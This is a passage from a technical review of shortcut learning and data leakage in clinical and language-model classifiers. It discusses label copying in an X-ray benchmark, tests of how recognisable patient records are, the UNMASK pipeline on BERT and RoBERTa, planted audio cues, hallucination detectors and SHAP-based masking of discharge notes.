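Bui and colleagues found that this had happened in the X-ray benchmark. They retrieved all 1.13 million diagnosis codes for its patients and looked for a rule that would reproduce the published labels. They could reproduce all eight labels for 10,477 of the 10,479 patients by searching the titles of the diagnosis codes from a single admission for keywords and copying the result to all of the patient's X-rays. Only 36.0% of the X-rays carried the labels of their own admission, while 31.9% had labels from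 an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one.

Many of the copied labels were still correct, because chronic conditions persist and most patients have few of the eight diagnoses at any time. When Bui and colleagues applied the same rule to each X-ray's own admission, at least one label changed on 36.8% of the X-rays. (The similarity to 36.0% is a coincidence.) Errors were common for acute conditions. About a third of the X-rays labelled positive for pneumonia, and 40% of those labelled positive for a fracture, were negative when labelled from their own admission.

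The keywords caused further errors. The most frequent match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis *without* a current fracture. "Lung cancer" matched malignant tumours anywhere in the body, and only 14.4% of the positive patients had a cancer that started in the lung or bronchus.

Copying labels could raise the score in this benchmark, even though wrong labels usually make a task harder. It gave every patient one constant set of labels, which is easy to predict for any model that can recognise the patient. The 11 record values probably came from the same admission as the labels, so they would have matched the labels better than they matched the X-rays. In live use, a clinician wants to know what is wrong with the patient now, and the benchmark score is a poor measure of how well the model can do that. At a second hospital, the inflated score may reappear if the same script copies labels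 in the same way, but it will fall if someone labels each visit properly, even though the model and the medicine are unchanged.

### Two tests that need no prediction model

The lookup table works when records match exactly. Hourly measurements rarely do, but they may still be recognisable. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (Hendel, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes two tests of how recognisable a dataset's records are. Both can be run before anyone trains a model to predict the outcome. The main medical data are hourly records of 40,336 intensive-care stays from a public sepsis-prediction competition, but the tests use only patients who never developed sepsis.

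The *identity test* measures whether a classifier can tell that two records belong to the same patient. It works as follows:

1. Divide the patients into a training group and a test group.
2. Pick a patient and an hour, say hour 10, and a gap of between 6 and 24 hours, say 12.
3. Form a "same" pair from that patient's records at hours 10 and 22.
4. Form a "different" pair from the same record at hour 10 and another patient's record at hour 22.
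5. Train a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of pair, and measure its AUROC on pairs from the test group.

Both pairs start from the same record and span the same hours, so the classifier cannot use the time or the gap between records to tell them apart. If nothing specific to a patient persists between records, the classifier can do no better than chance.

In the *temporal test*, a classifier predicts which of two records from one patient, 6 to 24 hours apart, came first. Recognising the patient doesn't help, because both records belong to the same person. If the records contain no trace of how far into the stay they are, the classifier can again do no better than chance.

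In both tests, guessing means an expected AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the proof is short. Call the classifier's AUROC on the test pairs A, with ties counting as half. Now exchange the two items in every matched pair, so that each takes the other's label. Every comparison that the classifier got right is now wrong, and the reverse, so A becomes 1 − A. The null hypothesis states that this exchange makes no difference to the distribution of the data, so the expected value of A must be the same before and after:

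E[A] = E[1 − A], and therefore E[A] = 0.5

This holds for any classifier that has not seen the test labels, and for any number of pairs. A single run can land above or below 0.5 by chance, so Hendel averages over several draws and reports intervals. A result clearly above 0.5 shows that the records contain the information. A result near 0.5 is weaker evidence that they don't, because a better classifier or a different gap might have produced a higher result.

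### How filling gaps makes patients recognisable

A common way to fill gaps in intensive-care tables is to carry the last measured value forward until a new one arrives. In Hendel's data, this raised the identity test's AUROC from 0.916 to 0.993. The likely reason is that the filled rows repeat a distinctive combination of values. For example, if a laboratory reports a creatinine of 1.37 in the morning and nobody repeats the test, that value appears in every row for the rest of the day, and few other patients have it together with the same potassium and platelet count.

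Hendel then measured the effect on a real task, predicting whether sepsis will begin within the next 12 hours. The experiment scores two models on the same test hours. One model trained only on other patients, while the other also trained on some of the test patients' remaining hours, which replaced an equal number of rows from other patients. The versions of the data differ only in how they fill in missing values, and all include counts of how often staff took each measurement in the past six hours.

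| How the gaps are filled | AUROC of the identity test | Sepsis AUROC, patients shared | Sepsis AUROC, patients held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left empty | 0.916 | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| Average value | 0.914 | 0.725 | 0.693 |
| Last value, for up to 6 hours | 0.946 | 0.816 | 0.706 |
| Estimate from a regression model | 0.978 | 0.808 | 0.734 |
| Last value, without limit | 0.993 | 0.887 | 0.740 |

Carrying values forward without limit looks 0.163 better than leaving the gaps empty when training and test share patients, but only 0.046 better when patients are held out. The method does help, but the shared-patient test exaggerates the benefit more than threefold. That test could also lead a team to choose the wrong method, because carrying values forward beats the regression model by 0.079 when patients are shared but by a negligible 0.006 when they are not.

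A second dataset, with death in hospital as the outcome, gave a similar result. The advantage was 0.150 with shared patients and 0.068 without them. This is only a partial replication because one of the hospitals that supplied the first dataset also supplied the second.

A high score on the identity test could mean that the classifier recognises kinds of patient rather than individuals. A frail patient on a ventilator, for example, is easy to tell from one recovering well from surgery. Hendel therefore repeated the test with the "different" patient drawn from the five most similar ones available. The AUROC fell only from 0.993 to 0.977 for carried-forward data, but from 0.916 to 0.790 when the gaps were left empty. Drawing the other patient from the same hospital had a smaller effect, lowering the two figures to 0.989 and 0.879. The hospital thus seems to account for only a little of what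 makes records recognisable.

Splitting by date does not keep each patient's records on one side of the split either. Hendel also ran the tests on other kinds of log, including hard drive and mortgage records, where each drive or loan corresponds to a patient. When the test period began after 80% of the timeline, 95% of the drives and 75% of the loans had records both before and after the split. Models that had seen the same drives or loans in training still scored about 0.04 higher than models that had not.

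### The clock and the measurement counts

The temporal test gave an AUROC of 0.718 on the intensive-care data. Measurement counts without clinical values gave 0.634, because staff take measurements at different rates as a stay goes on. Most of the temporal pattern is common to all patients. The classifier still reached 0.697 when Hendel took the later record from a different patient.

A model that predicts sepsis can use the same pattern. On patients held out of training, the hour of the stay alone predicted sepsis with an AUROC of 0.728. Adding the measurement counts raised this to 0.761, still without any temperature, blood pressure or laboratory result. Adding the clinical values raised it by only another 0.018, to 0.779. Someone who saw only the last figure might reasonably assume that the model relied on the patient's physiology. All three figures come from a slightly stricter version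 of the task, in which every negative hour has a full 12 hours of follow-up.

Clinical values may matter more in other settings, since this result comes from one dataset and one prediction horizon. Lyu and colleagues report a different pattern. For 19 intensive-care outcomes, a model given only which events had appeared in the previous 24 hours reached a mean AUROC of 0.775. Adding counts and summaries of the values raised it to 0.835. A model given only the patient's age and timing information reached 0.550. Timing probably helped little because every prediction was made 24 hours after admission, whereas Hendel's model made predictions throughout the stay. Predicting at a fixed time after admission is therefore one way to keep a model from using the hour of the stay as a cue.

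It is harder to decide whether measurement counts are shortcuts. Like the test orders that Guo and colleagues studied, they reflect both the patient's condition and local practice. They are available in live use, so they are not leakage, but they may transfer poorly. The predictions of a model that depends on them may also mostly reflect what staff already suspect, a concern that also applies to sepsis scores that follow clinicians' actions. Every hospital can record the hour of the stay, but its relation to sepsis presumably depends on how early a hospital moves patients into intensive care.

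### From a recognisable record to an inflated score

Neither test examines a prediction model, so neither can show that a model relies on what the classifier found. Recognisable records also don't always inflate the score, as several of Hendel's results show. Students could be identified from their activity on a course website somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.660, but sharing students between training and test made no clear difference to the score. Ship records gave an identity AUROC of 0.955 and a gain from sharing of 0.019. Intensive-care records with values carried forward for six hours gave a similar identity AUROC, 0.946, but three times the gain, 0.057, on a comparable task. The identity test's score therefore can't be converted into an estimate of inflation.

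How researchers split the data matters at least as much. In another version of the sepsis experiment, Hendel let the model train on a test patient's earlier hours, but not later ones, and only if their outcome was already known at the time of the prediction. Having seen the patient no longer gave the model an advantage. With values carried forward without limit, the difference was −0.007, although patients were as recognisable as before.

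This is good evidence that training on a patient's *future* hours causes the inflation, but it doesn't show that training on their past hours is harmless. All the earlier hours in the experiment were negative, because a patient whose sepsis started before the test period would have had no later hours to predict. By recognising a patient, the model could therefore learn only that sepsis had not started yet. With a condition that recurs, such as heart failure, a patient's past would contain positive cases too, and a model might gain from recognising the patient. That gain would be legitimate for a clinic that follows the same people for years, but it would not transfer to a new clinic.

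### An order for the checks

Some checks only make sense after others, and the cheap ones can save a lot of work. A reasonable order is:

1. **Decide when the model will predict, and for whom.** If it will meet new patients, keep each patient's records on one side of the split, whatever the identity test shows. If it will follow known patients, train only on what staff knew before each prediction.
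2. **Find a timestamp for every input.** Remove anything that has none, or date it to discharge. Stop all records by a rule that ignores the outcome. If an input has two plausible timestamps, score a simple model with each.
3. **Rebuild the labels from the source codes.** Check that each label comes from the right episode, and read the titles of the codes that matched. Ask also how long after the real event staff tend to record it.
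4. **Count patients as well as records.** Try a lookup table, and compare scores on familiar and new patients. For language models, list the patients behind every labelled example and every stored output.
5. **Run the identity and temporal tests on each version of the data.** If a processing step makes patients easier to recognise, compare results with and without that step on held-out patients.
6. **Fit a baseline that sees only the hour and the measurement counts.** Use the same patients, outcome and split as for the full model, and report the difference. If it is small, find out how the next hospital schedules its measurements before moving the model there.

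## Experiments with planted or known shortcuts

Checks on the data can list cues that a model might use, but researchers need a detection method to find out which ones it does use, and they have to test whether that method works. They can count its hits, misses and false alarms only when they know the model's shortcuts in advance, which makes ordinary hospital records unsuitable for the test. If a method identifies time of day as a shortcut in a discharge model, researchers have no list of the model's true shortcuts to compare the result with, and if it finds nothing, they can't tell what it missed.

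One way to know which shortcuts a dataset contains is to plant one. Researchers tie some feature to the label in the training data, train a model, and see whether the detection method finds the feature. They can choose how strong the correlation is, and train a second model without it for comparison. They still have to check that the model learned the cue, because models ignore some of the cues available to them. The other way is to use a dataset whose quirks earlier researchers have documented. These quirks arose by accident, as they would in a hospital's data, but the list is probably incomplete, so an unlisted cue that a method reports may be either a false positive or a real shortcut that nobody had documented.

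### Language inference as a test bed

The best-known documented case is natural language inference, the task on which D'Amour and colleagues trained their 100 classifiers. A model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Much of the data comes from crowd workers, who wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that the workers' habits left patterns in the text. For example, words like "no" and "never" are disproportionately common in contradictions.

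In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, a test set that checks whether a model uses the shortcut of inferring entailment from shared words. For example, "The nurse called the surgeon" does not entail "The surgeon called the nurse", although both sentences use the same words. A model that always follows this shortcut scores 50%, because the shortcut gives the right answer in half of the examples. HANS is therefore like a second site where word overlap no longer predicts the label.

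### How UNMASK looks for shortcuts

*UNMASK* automates the search, from proposing cues to testing whether a classifier depends on them. Its evaluation used MNLI, a large language-inference dataset, and two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, chosen because earlier work had established which cues each model uses.

To start the search, GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, for example by testing whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description. On MNLI, 172 of 625 proposals remained after this check and the removal of duplicates.

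The patterns then go through a statistical filter. The code runs on all 5,000 examples, and Fisher's exact test measures how surprising the resulting counts would be if the pattern and the label were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, so up to about 26 would pass a 5% threshold by chance even if every pattern were useless. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore tightens the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of the associations it reports are false. The largest p-value that passed was 0.004. A pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning the label's odds are at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present, and it must pass again on a held-back 30% of the examples. After some further filters, the ten best-scoring patterns go forward.

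The remaining steps examine the trained classifier. A screening step uses examples that contain the cue but whose true label is not the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, it may be following the cue.

The decisive step is a counterfactual edit, in which GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern while keeping the true relation between the sentences. Swapping in a synonym does not count. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B then labels the rewritten pair without seeing the intended answer. If a rewrite fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. The developers call a pattern *exploited* if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the cue's label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p < 0.01 in a paired t-test. They compare probabilities,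 although the theory section recommends log-odds.

### Nine patterns on BERT, six on RoBERTa

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and retraining with three random seeds did not change which patterns were confirmed.

| Pattern | Label it goes with | Odds ratio | Average fall on BERT (points) | Edited pairs | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
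| Sentences share over half the words of the shorter one | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Shared words make up over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | 152 | Both |
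| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

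The pattern with the strongest association, in the last row, failed the test on both models. The developers take this as a sign that models don't always use a pattern that is strongly correlated in the data. That may be true, but this row is poor evidence for it. BERT's average fall was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that passed, but the test had only 27 pairs. The developers calculate that it had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The result is best treated as inconclusive, and tests of any rare cue, such as a phrase that only one ward uses, will have the same problem.

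The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is much better evidence. Both models learned from the same data and were tested on the same edited pairs, so the odds ratios and edits are identical and only the model differs. On the pattern that combines "there" or "is" with "no" or "none", BERT's probabilities fell clearly while RoBERTa's hardly moved (t = −3.13 and −0.11). The other two differences are less clear, because RoBERTa's p-values were 0.10 and 0.17 on a few dozen pairs each. But one clear case is enough to establish that a data audit can't determine which cues a model has taken up.

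All ten patterns passed the screening step on both models, so that step would not have revealed the difference. RoBERTa did over-predict contradiction in sentences with these cues, presumably because of something else in those sentences.

RoBERTa still exploits the general negation pattern, though, and every pair with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis also matches that pattern. So the finding concerns particular combinations of words.

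A verdict of "exploited" is also a poor guide to how badly a model will do where the cue misleads. The t-statistics for the three word-overlap patterns were almost the same for BERT and RoBERTa, but BERT scored 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. BERT was right on nearly all the examples where overlap gives the correct answer, but on only 1% to 10% of those where it misleads, depending on the type of sentence. RoBERTa was right on 30% to 81% of the misleading examples. To estimate the loss of accuracy at a new site, an investigator needs examples in which the cue points to the wrong label.

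### Does removing the cues help?

If the method has found the right cues, training a model not to use them should improve its results where they mislead. Of the several ways the developers tried to do this with BERT, the best for HANS trained the main model alongside a small model that was given only whether each cue was present, so learning the cues itself would help the main model little. This approach also gave more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. BERT's HANS score rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, while its score on ordinary MNLI examples fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's HANS score rose by 4.08 points.

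Most of that gain may not depend on the search. With a simpler version of the same training, the ten discovered patterns brought BERT to 63.8%. A list of the ten single words most strongly associated with the labels brought it to 60.5%, achieving about 70% of the improvement. The developers ran the word list with only one random seed, while the score for the discovered patterns varied by about four points between seeds. Because a crude word list does nearly as well, a better HANS score is weak evidence that a method has found the right cues.

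The result on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, is stronger. Classifiers trained on it tend to treat the mention of a religious, ethnic or sexual minority as a sign of toxicity. UNMASK received no information about which groups the comments mention, but six of its ten patterns contained words for such groups. Together, these patterns covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked, all except "male" and "female".

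The developers used the patterns to build a balanced set of comments and retrained only the last layer of each classifier on it. Accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, formed by combining the two labels with the eight identities, rose from 59.0% to 71.8% on BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% on RoBERTa. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand. On BERT, the discovered patterns did better than the best simpler list of cues, which reached 68.2%. This advantage depends on the training method, because the plain word list did better than the discovered patterns by 3.4 points when a small cue-only model was trained alongside the main one.

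### When the cue is part of the task

The developers also tested the method on word patterns that it should not confirm as shortcuts. In film reviews, for example, "terrible" goes with a negative label because it expresses a negative opinion. The statistical filter picked out ten such patterns in each of two review datasets, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough for the edit test, which confirmed none of them. The average shifts were 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points. This check used one model and one random seed.

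That is reassuring, since a method that flags every strong association would be useless. The edit test measures whether a prediction stays the same when a cue is removed but the rest of the text still supports the label. A rewritten review is still negative and has to express this in other words, which the classifier can use just as well, so the classifier may still use "terrible" when the word is present.

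The same test gave a very different result on CivilComments, where removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest effect of all. An insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative. Either the classifier misses hostility that contains no stock insults, which would be a weakness, or the rewriting made the comments less hostile. The edits also removed several patterns at once when a comment contained more than one, so part of the 67-point drop may be due to other words.

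As with a surgeon's "likely home tomorrow", someone who knows the task has to decide whether such a cue is legitimate.

### Planted sounds

An experiment with audio classifiers comes closer to a proper count of hits and false alarms. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to recognise five sounds: applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each sound they chose a companion, such as laughter for applause, and built two training sets, one in which every applause clip also contained laughter and one in which none did. Audio is also a sequence, and part of the method would carry over to hourly measurements.

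The method finds which parts of a clip a classifier relies on by silencing short stretches and recording how the prediction changes. It keeps only the most influential 10% of the clip. Six audio-language models then describe what remains, and a text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring concepts. A concept counts if at least three of the six models produced it.

Bolaños and colleagues first determined which companions the classifiers had learned. They counted a companion as learned if the classifier trained with it did significantly better on test clips that contained it than on clips that did not. The scores below are the average of the recall for the target sound and the recall for everything else.

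| Sound and companion | Trained with companion, tested with / without it | Trained without companion, tested with / without it | Companion learned? | Description found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 | Yes | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 | Yes | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 | Yes | "Male speech" |
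| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 | Yes | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 | No | None |

The classifiers learned four of the five companions, and the method clearly identified three of them. It identified the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", though a person might recognize it as wind by listening to the clips. The method did not identify the clock, which the dog classifier had not learned, or any of the companions for the five classifiers trained without them, so Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms.

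To decide what a classifier learned, they compare its results on clips with and without the companion, and they say this isolates the companion's effect. But the two sets are different recordings, and one may simply be easier. Classifiers trained without the companion provide a check. On birds, such a classifier also did better on the windy clips, by 0.083, so nearly half of the 0.176 drop in the bird row may have nothing to do with a shortcut. On applause, the clips with laughter were harder for the classifier trained without them, so the drop of 0.075 probably understates how much the other classifier relied on laughter. All these figures are rough because each test set had only about 50 clips per class. Hospitals can make the same correction if they have a model trained without the suspected cue.

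"No false alarms" also has a narrow meaning here, because the applause classifier trained without laughter still produced the concepts "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". "Explosion" was probably a misdescription of the applause itself. Many of the clips contained crowds or music, and Bolaños and colleagues suggest that music cut off abruptly sounds like a beep. They count the discovery of such unplanned cues as a strength of the method. The classifier may use these cues, but they did not test whether removing crowd noise changes its predictions. Someone auditing a real model would find plausible cues and misdescriptions in the same list and would have to follow up each one.

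### Shortcuts and confidence

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a hospital could catch shortcuts just by monitoring the model's confidence, for example by sending uncertain predictions to a clinician. The researchers studied hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact, and planted a cue whose strength they could adjust.

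Researchers invented 20,000 people with six facts each, such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each fact with probability ρ, and otherwise the fact was random. The researchers trained small language models on texts about half of these people, then asked the models about people who were not in those texts. The models could only guess the answers, and the researchers measured how well various detectors identified the guesses. Most of the detectors use a measure of the model's uncertainty, and one uses its internal state.

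Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose towards 0.9. The likely reason is that a model with no information about a person spreads its probability over many cities, which an uncertainty measure can detect. If the surname is associated with one city, the model gives that city a high probability whether or not the person appeared in its training data. The result was the same when the researchers added the invented facts to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

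Training the models to answer "I don't know" did not solve the problem. With a stronger cue, they refused fewer questions about unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Models with a billion parameters did no better in this respect than models with 100 million.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect in GPT-5 and three other large models, using ordinary factual questions. They could not plant a cue in these questions, so they measured how often the things named in the question and the model's answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles. Confidence rose with this overlap, and on the two models where they could run the full set of detectors, most detectors performed close to chance when the overlap was highest. This is weaker evidence than the planted experiment, because questions about closely linked things may also differ in other ways, such as how plausible the wrong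 answers are.

The experiments tested factual recall, not classifiers that move between hospitals, but the same mechanism appears in the worked example from the theory section. At site A, the model that follows the stock phrase has 80% accuracy and 80% average confidence. Where the phrase is unrelated to the label, accuracy falls to 50%, but average confidence falls only to 77%. If the association is reversed, accuracy is 20% and average confidence is still 73%. A monitor that tracks confidence would show a drop of only 7 points even though the model had become less accurate than guessing.

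### Edits that change the meaning

Every method that edits the input assumes that the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) shows how much can depend on this assumption. Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs stay consistent when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. It doesn't need labels, which makes it attractive at a new site that has none.

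Chen and Besenk tested classifiers for film reviews, news topics and software bug reports. They masked one word at a time to find the most influential one, then deleted it or had a language model replace it with something weaker. They then used automatic checks to estimate whether the original and edited texts imply each other and to measure whether the edited text still reads naturally.

Deleting the most influential word from film reviews changed the prediction of DistilBERT, a small model, in 17.57% of cases. The figure was 1.71% when counting only edits that passed both checks, so about nine in ten apparent failures came from edits that might have changed the meaning or broken the sentence. Some of those edits were probably fine, because the meaning check is strict. In a comparison with human judgements, people thought that 66 of the 108 edits it rejected had kept the right label, and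 they agreed with it on 94.7% of the edits it accepted. People judged 74.1% of the weakened versions written by the language model to be both natural and faithful to the label, compared with 19.3% of the plain deletions.

UNMASK uses rewriting and checks every edit, but it measures small average shifts, so even a few bad edits matter. A person reviewed 100 of the edits it had accepted and found that 94 clearly kept the label. On language inference, 45 out of 50 did. The other five were borderline edits that softened the text, for example by turning "never" into "rarely". If one edit in ten really turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a sound classifier responded by lowering its probability of contradiction from 90% to 10%, those edits alone would lower the average probability by 8 points, about as much as BERT's fell on the negation patterns.

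That calculation is pessimistic, and RoBERTa's results partly answer it. RoBERTa is the more accurate model, so its predictions should have changed if the edits had changed the right answer, yet they barely changed under the edits for one of BERT's patterns. A second model is thus a useful control on the quality of the edits. It doesn't help with the word-overlap patterns, where both models' predictions changed. For those, the developers could have made equally large edits that leave the overlap in place and checked that the predictions stayed the same.

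Chen and Besenk did not plant a cue or work from a documented list, so their study can't show what share of shortcuts their method finds, but it does find good candidates. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. Like a hospital's note template, the agency's name identifies the source of the text but not its subject. Other models misclassified bug reports when the word "bug" was removed, even though an error message remained. This resembles the discharge model's reliance on written discharge plans.

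Choosing words by their influence helped only slightly. When a language model weakened the most influential word, 4.63% of the edits led to a changed prediction that passed the checks, compared with 3.91% when it weakened a random word.

### Cues that nobody proposes

An edit can test only a cue that a person or a model has already thought of. The UNMASK paper describes its method as independently rediscovering the known language-inference artefacts, but GPT-4o has probably read papers about them. Its prompt also mentions word overlap and length ratios as examples of things to check, and four of the ten final patterns are of these kinds. The result therefore shows that the pipeline can confirm well-known cues, but not that it can find unknown ones. CivilComments is a somewhat better test of discovery, although classifiers' reactions to identity terms are also well known. A language model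 would not have this prior knowledge of the artefacts in a particular hospital's notes, because nobody has published a list of them.

The filters can also discard cues that a hospital should worry about. UNMASK drops any pattern that occurs in more than 90% of the examples with a given label, because it probably defines the label. If a hospital uses one template for nearly all patients who are about to go home, the filter would drop that template. The filter is optional, and for clinical data it would be better to turn it off and read the extra candidates. UNMASK also requires a pattern to occur at least five times in the 3,500 examples of the first round, so the search cannot find a habit that affects fewer than one note in 700. Nor can it find shortcuts in topic or writing style, because nobody can write them as a simple yes-or-no rule.

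Coded event histories would suit the first stages fairly well, because a rule such as "creatinine measured outside the morning round" is easy to write as code. The edits would be harder, because they could introduce invented test results.

It is also unclear how far results on BERT and RoBERTa apply to larger models. Whether a stronger model relies less on a cue seems to depend on the cue. RoBERTa, which was pretrained more thoroughly than BERT, did much better with misleading word overlap, but on CivilComments it started out 3.3 points worse than BERT on the worst group. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from size between 100 million and a billion parameters. A hospital therefore can't assume that a newer model is safe because an older one passed.

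Planted cues are also much simpler than a hospital's workflow. Laughter is a single sound with a name, and a surname is a single word in a fixed place. Signs that staff are worried, like the test times and panels in the kidney data, may be spread over many events and mixed with real information about the patient. A method may therefore find a simple planted cue and still miss cues that come from the workflow, though a method that fails even the simple test is not worth trying on hospital records.

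A more realistic trial would plant a cue in the records themselves. Researchers could add a harmless order code to the histories of 80% of positive patients and 20% of negative ones, train a health-record model, and see which detection methods find it. They could then vary the strength of the association, as Wang and colleagues did, and spread the cue over several events until detection fails. This would give a hospital some idea of how subtle a shortcut has to be before its checks miss it.

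## Looking inside the model for reliance on a shortcut

Inspecting the model might reveal cues that nobody thought to edit and show whether the model uses a cue to make predictions or only encodes it. Researchers have three main tools for this. Attribution methods score each part of the input by its effect on the prediction. A probe tests whether a property, such as the hospital an input came from, can be predicted from the model's internal state. A sparse autoencoder splits that state into many small features, in the hope that a person can understand each one.

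### Scoring the words in a note

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, is a widely used attribution method. It divides a prediction among the words of a note. Imagine hiding all the words and then revealing them one at a time. Each word changes the prediction by some amount when it appears, and the amount depends on which words are already visible. The SHAP score of word i is the average change over every possible order:

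φ(i) = average over all orders of [prediction with i and the words before it − prediction with only the words before it]

Suppose a discharge model predicts a 20% chance of next-day discharge from a note when "home" and "tomorrow" are both hidden, 35% when only "home" is visible, 30% when only "tomorrow" is visible, and 70% when both are. Revealing "home" adds 15 points if "tomorrow" is hidden and 40 if it is visible, so "home" gets the average, 27.5. Revealing "tomorrow" adds 10 or 35 points, so it gets 22.5. The two scores add up to 50 points, the full rise from 20% to 70%.

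The words in a long note can be hidden in too many orders to try them all, so the software samples some. Hiding words also produces texts unlike any real note, and the model's output on such texts may not mean much.

A more serious problem for shortcut detection arises when several cues carry the same information. Suppose a note contains ten phrases that give away the discharge plan, and any one of them raises the prediction from 20% to 70%, after which the others add nothing. Whichever phrase is added first gets all 50 points, so each scores 5 on average. No phrase stands out, although together they account for the whole increase. Signs of staff concern in a patient's record could be spread across many cues in this way.

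### Masking the discharge words

Cho and colleagues used SHAP both to explain their discharge model and to change it. They first trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model pretrained on clinical text, on notes already filtered by timestamp. They then computed SHAP scores on the training notes and averaged the absolute values of each word's scores. The timestamp filter had not removed discharge words such as "dc", which still ranked among the largest contributors.

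Cho and colleagues then replaced words with a mask symbol if they had among the highest average scores and also appeared on a list of discharge-related terms written in advance. They retrained the model on the masked notes with the same settings and tested it on unmasked ones.

| Model | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| Retrained on masked notes | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |

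Precision is the share of predicted next-day discharges that happened, and recall is the share of actual next-day discharges that the model predicted. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The score improved even though the model ranked patients slightly less well, which suggests better calibration. Cho and colleagues conclude that the retrained model relies less on discharge words and predicts more cautiously.

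The retrained model's caution may be an artifact of the masking. In the masked training notes, mask symbols replace the discharge words, so a model could learn to use the symbols themselves to predict discharge. The test notes contain no mask symbols, so such a model would lack its best evidence and give every note a lower probability of discharge. The precision and recall are consistent with this, since they imply that the original model predicted about 11% more next-day discharges than there were, and the retrained model about 14% fewer. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that mask symbols could become predictive, and that they did not compare their results with masking random words. It would also help to add "dc" to test notes or delete it, and compare how much each model's log-odds change.

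The procedure masked only words on a list, so it confirmed a suspicion about discharge words but could easily miss other cues. Cho and colleagues selected notes by the same outcome-dependent rule as in their leakage study, so a mention of the third day after surgery would again reveal the answer, and no list of discharge terms would contain it. Masking can also leave the plan readable. In their example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only the word "tomorrow". If surgeons' plans are legitimate evidence, some of the listed words should not have been masked.

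Decision trees trained on coded data, without any notes, did better than either version, reaching an AUROC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042. A hospital worried about phrases in its notes could use this kind of model instead, but its predictions depended mainly on procedure codes and demographics, so someone would need to check when staff enter those codes.

### When nobody suspects the cue

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who, unlike Cho and colleagues, don't know what to look for. The study used images, but its design would suit any kind of input.

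The researchers planted a cue in the training images of one class: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They classified a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue. They did this before looking at any explanations of the models' predictions.

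For hand X-rays with the tag, four attribution methods highlighted roughly the right place. The similarity between their maps and a map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps for normal models, which did not use the tag, also resembled the tag-only map, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. All four methods performed poorly on the blur, which has no sharp outline to highlight.

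Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

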